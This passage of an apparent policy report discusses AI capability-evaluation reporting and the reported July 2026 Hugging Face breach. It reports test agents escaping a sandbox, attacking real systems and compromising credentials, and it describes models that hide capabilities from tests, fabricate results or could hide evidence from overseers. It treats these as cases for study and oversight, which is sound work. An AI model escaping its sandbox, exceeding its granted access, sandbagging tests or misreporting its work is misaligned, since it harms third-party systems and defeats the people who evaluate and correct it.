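Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing it and never raises a false alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.8%, and three low scores cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 125. If there is also a 10% chance that all three fail together, because the model recognises the tests and hides its ability or because the same weak prompting spoils them, the chance of three misses rises to 10.7%, and the low scores cut the odds by a factor of only about 9. More tests of the same kind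 would hardly improve on that. A developer would do better to add a different kind of evidence, such as a human uplift study or an outside team's attempt at elicitation.

A low score can therefore support only a limited claim. It might show, for instance, that a capable team spent eight weeks with particular tools and could not get Apex 2.7 to the level of science undergraduates, but it can't by itself show that nobody will. Barnett and Thiergart object to arguing for safety from tests with unmet assumptions. Their objection is reasonable for a model that may be hiding what it can do, but stricter than necessary for misuse by people with few resources, whose efforts a good team can plausibly match.

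The Singapore group still wants evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk. STREAM includes most of these items, but its coverage is weakest on the assumptions, which matter most for a claim of safety.

### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. They reached the internet after finding a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI first reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the benchmark, but METR later investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to understand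 how the scoring worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days and also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

A break-in like this can invalidate the score, since a model that has seen the answers or the scoring method is no longer doing the task. It also shows that the agents can attack real systems, an ability no one had asked them to demonstrate, and that finding is probably more important than the score. STREAM's criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote for chemistry and biology benchmarks, don't cover such events. A report on a test like this one could list every setting and result without mentioning the break-in.

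The law may not require disclosure either. Arnold and Llerena examined the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach meets all these conditions, and they find the last one the hardest to satisfy.

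The breach led to several proposals, most of them about governments and investigators:

- Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover unexpected events that change what governments or the public know about the risks, including events involving unreleased models. Companies could file many of these reports periodically, and could combine and anonymise them.
- Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked Congress to consider mandatory incident reporting and independent safety evaluations, in Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.
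- Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. They noted that, as far as they knew, the only outsiders to examine the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.
- METR published a post in July on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents and share what they find. It wants companies to log incidents systematically, and wants outsiders to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones.

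METR's proposal comes closest to a rule for evaluation reports, because a company that kept such a log could publish the entries about a test alongside its results. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents that could go in such logs, in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox or fabricating results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which GovAI published in 2025, before the breach, offers a starting point for what a log should contain. It recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident.

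A disclosure rule would still depend on the developer noticing a problem. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour. During that week, it could have reported in good faith that nothing unusual had happened. In October, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security, since AI systems could start to cover up evidence of what they have done.

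With little extra work, evaluators could also report whether any run reached a system outside the test, how staff would have known if one had, and how they scored any affected runs, as METR disclosed for GPT-5.6 Sol.
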